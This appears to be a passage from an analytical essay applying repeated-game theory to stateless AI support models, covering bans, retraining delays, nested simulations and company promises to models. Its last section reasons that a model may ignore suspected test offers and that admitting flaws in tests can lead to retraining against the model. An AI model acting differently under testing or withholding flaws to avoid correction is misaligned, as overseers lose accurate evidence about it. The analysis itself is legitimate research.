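The newcomer problem returns when the shop issues the first token. If every new account gets one free, a cheat can keep opening accounts. If new customers have to buy it, the price must be at least 0.56 when d is 0.9, so that paying it again next round costs more than the 0.5 gained by exploiting a refund. Honest customers then have to pay a deposit to deter cheats. If tokens can change hands, a cheat could also buy one from an honest customer who is leaving. The shop could prevent this by tying each token to an account, but the token would then be equivalent to a flag.

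Tokens also work only if someone can determine whether a claim was honest. A shop that can't tell whether the parcel was damaged doesn't know whose token to return.

### Bans and retraining

The shop and the developer can respond to exploitation without giving the instance any information, most simply by banning the customer. If a banned customer gets 0 a round, she does worse than under mutual defection, which gives her 1. The threat of a ban is then enough to make her cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma as long as d is at least 2/5. The ban fails if the shop doesn't recognise her when she returns under another name.

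Retraining the model or rewriting its instructions is slower. Suppose the policy can change only every *L* rounds. A customer who starts defecting right after a change gets 5 a round until the next one, and 1 a round after it. She prefers to cooperate when

3 ≥ 5(1 − d^L) + d^L

which simplifies to d^L ≥ 1/2. With d at 0.9, *L* can be at most 6, and with d at 0.99, at most 68. In the trust game, a customer who exploits every refund gets 1.5 until the policy changes and 0 afterwards, so the condition is d^L ≥ 1/3 and the limits are 10 and 109.

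| Rounds between policy changes | Smallest d in the prisoner's dilemma | Average number of sessions this implies | Smallest d in the trust game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.333 |
| 7 | 0.906 | 11 | 0.855 |
| 30 | 0.977 | 44 | 0.964 |
| 90 | 0.992 | 130 | 0.988 |

When releases come every 90 days, the next one can therefore deter a daily customer only if she expects to keep coming for more than four months. With software that updates a flag overnight, she needs to expect only two sessions.

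*Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 working draft by Clifton and Riché, proposes learning algorithms that punish in this delayed way. The algorithms divide time into blocks. If the other side cooperated throughout the last block, the algorithm trains and plays a policy that maximises a measure of joint welfare, such as the sum of both payoffs. If the other side defected at any point, the algorithm spends the next block learning and playing a policy that holds the other side's payoff down, then returns to cooperating. Clifton and Riché prove that two such algorithms are best responses to each other when each can verify whether the other is following the cooperative algorithm.

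They also evaluate payoffs as averages over an unlimited future, so a delay of any fixed length doesn't change the average. Delay does matter to a customer who discounts the future, and the limits on *L* show how much.

When the players can't verify each other's algorithms, Clifton and Riché use a statistical test to infer defection from behaviour. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma, two copies of their algorithm reached the best joint payoffs. Against a naive learner that pursued only its own reward, the algorithm detected the defection and both players ended up defecting.

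Their algorithm faces one opponent, whereas a retrained support model faces all the shop's customers. If the shop responds to fraud by making the model stricter, honest customers are affected too. The threat also barely deters any one cheat, because the shop would probably have made the same change without her. Suppose the policy reacts every round, but her defection changes the decision only with probability *π*. She then cooperates only if *d* is at least 1/(1 + *π*), the same formula as for a record that catches a defection with probability *π*. If *π* is 1%, *d* must be above 0.99.

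Group punishment can work in small groups. In models by Kandori and Ellison, players who can't identify each other sustain cooperation because one defection would spread through the whole group. Bhaskar and Thomas report that in experiments by Duffy and Ochs, cooperation among randomly matched players was hard to sustain even in groups of six to ten. Camera and Casari had more success, but with groups of four. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that large groups with a few players who never cooperate need communication to sustain cooperation. A shop with thousands of customers is better off punishing individual accounts than the whole group.

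### Simulating the session first

Two software agents can create a history without a record of any earlier session. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a device that has both agents' code, simulates their encounter before they play the prisoner's dilemma, and shows both of them the result.

A single simulation doesn't help. An agent that has been shown a simulation knows it is the real agent, because the simulated agents saw nothing before they acted. No one will react to its choice, so it defects.

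Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on at each level. At every level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device won't run a simulation, in which case the agents at that level must act immediately. An agent that has watched eight nested encounters can't tell whether it is real or a copy whose actions the agents one level up are about to observe.

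Grim trigger now works. Each agent cooperates if it has seen no defection in the simulations below it, and otherwise defects. If a copy defects, every agent above it defects, including the real ones. Defecting benefits an agent only in the real encounter, so an agent that is probably a copy does better by cooperating.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game whose discount factor is the probability *p* of running another simulation. The deepest simulation finishes first and corresponds to round one, and the real encounter corresponds to the last round. The chance that exactly *k* simulated encounters come before the real one is (1 − *p*)*p*^k, which is the weight discounting gives to a payoff *k* rounds ahead. In the prisoner's dilemma, *p* therefore has to be at least 1/2. Counting the real encounter, the agents play the game twice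 on average if *p* is 1/2 and ten times if *p* is 0.9.

This suits a stateless model because everything it needs is in the current prompt. The counterpart gains no advantage from its archive of past sessions as long as each session's own simulations keep that session cooperative.

However, the device has to run both sides, which rules out a human customer. The agents must also be unable to tell a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues discuss the objection that a sufficiently capable agent could always find an experiment that reveals the difference. An agent that consults its own archive or the live internet would need identical access in every copy. An order number that appeared only in the real session would be enough to end cooperation.

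Because the setup is equivalent to a repeated game, it also allows the unfair outcomes of the folk theorem. For example, one agent could threaten to defect unless the other lets itself be exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to agree to use such a device only if it leaves both sides better off.

A related proposal by Oesterheld needs no joint device. Each program simulates the other and copies its move, but with a small probability it cooperates without running the simulation, which stops the chain of simulations from going on forever. If that probability is 1%, a program that always defects averages 1.04 against Oesterheld's program, while two of Oesterheld's programs cooperate with each other and get 3 each.

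### Promises to a model

Sometimes the party that keeps records is the company that runs the model. Suppose an AI company tells an instance that if it reports a flaw in its own behaviour, the company will donate to a charity of the model's choice. The instance must decide whether to rely on this promise, so it is the truster and the company is the trustee. It can't check whether the company has made such promises before or kept them, so a company that has honoured every promise for years looks the same to it as one that has broken them all.

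The company could describe its past payments in the prompt, but because it writes the prompt, it can leave out the promises it broke, as Pei's firm can. Pei concludes that even slight doubt about a firm's willingness to honor a commitment to behave well and keep its record intact seriously reduces the value of that commitment. Unlike Pei's firm, the company can invent entries as well as erase them.

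Matters get worse if the company also tests its models with fake offers. If nine offers in ten are tests, and the company keeps every real promise, an instance that accepts an offer gets what it was promised one time in ten. Tests with no consequences need not deter it, because an instance that cares only about real outcomes can ignore the cases in which its choice changes nothing, like the simulated agents that Kovarik and colleagues describe. But if the company retrains the model on flaws it admits to in a test, the admission works against the model, which gets nothing in return.

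Better evidence would have to come from outside the prompt. Public reports of kept promises could enter the training data of later models, which would then start each session with some knowledge of the company's conduct. This takes at least one model release, and the company chooses the training data. An independent organisation could also hold the money and publish accounts that the instance looks up with a search tool. The results would reach the instance through the company's software, so this helps only if the instance has grounds to believe they are genuine.

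The company can also deliver its side of the bargain first and rely on the instance to do its part. This makes the company the truster and the model the trustee. The company is better suited to the role of truster because it keeps the logs and can run thousands of sessions to find out how often the model honours such a bargain.
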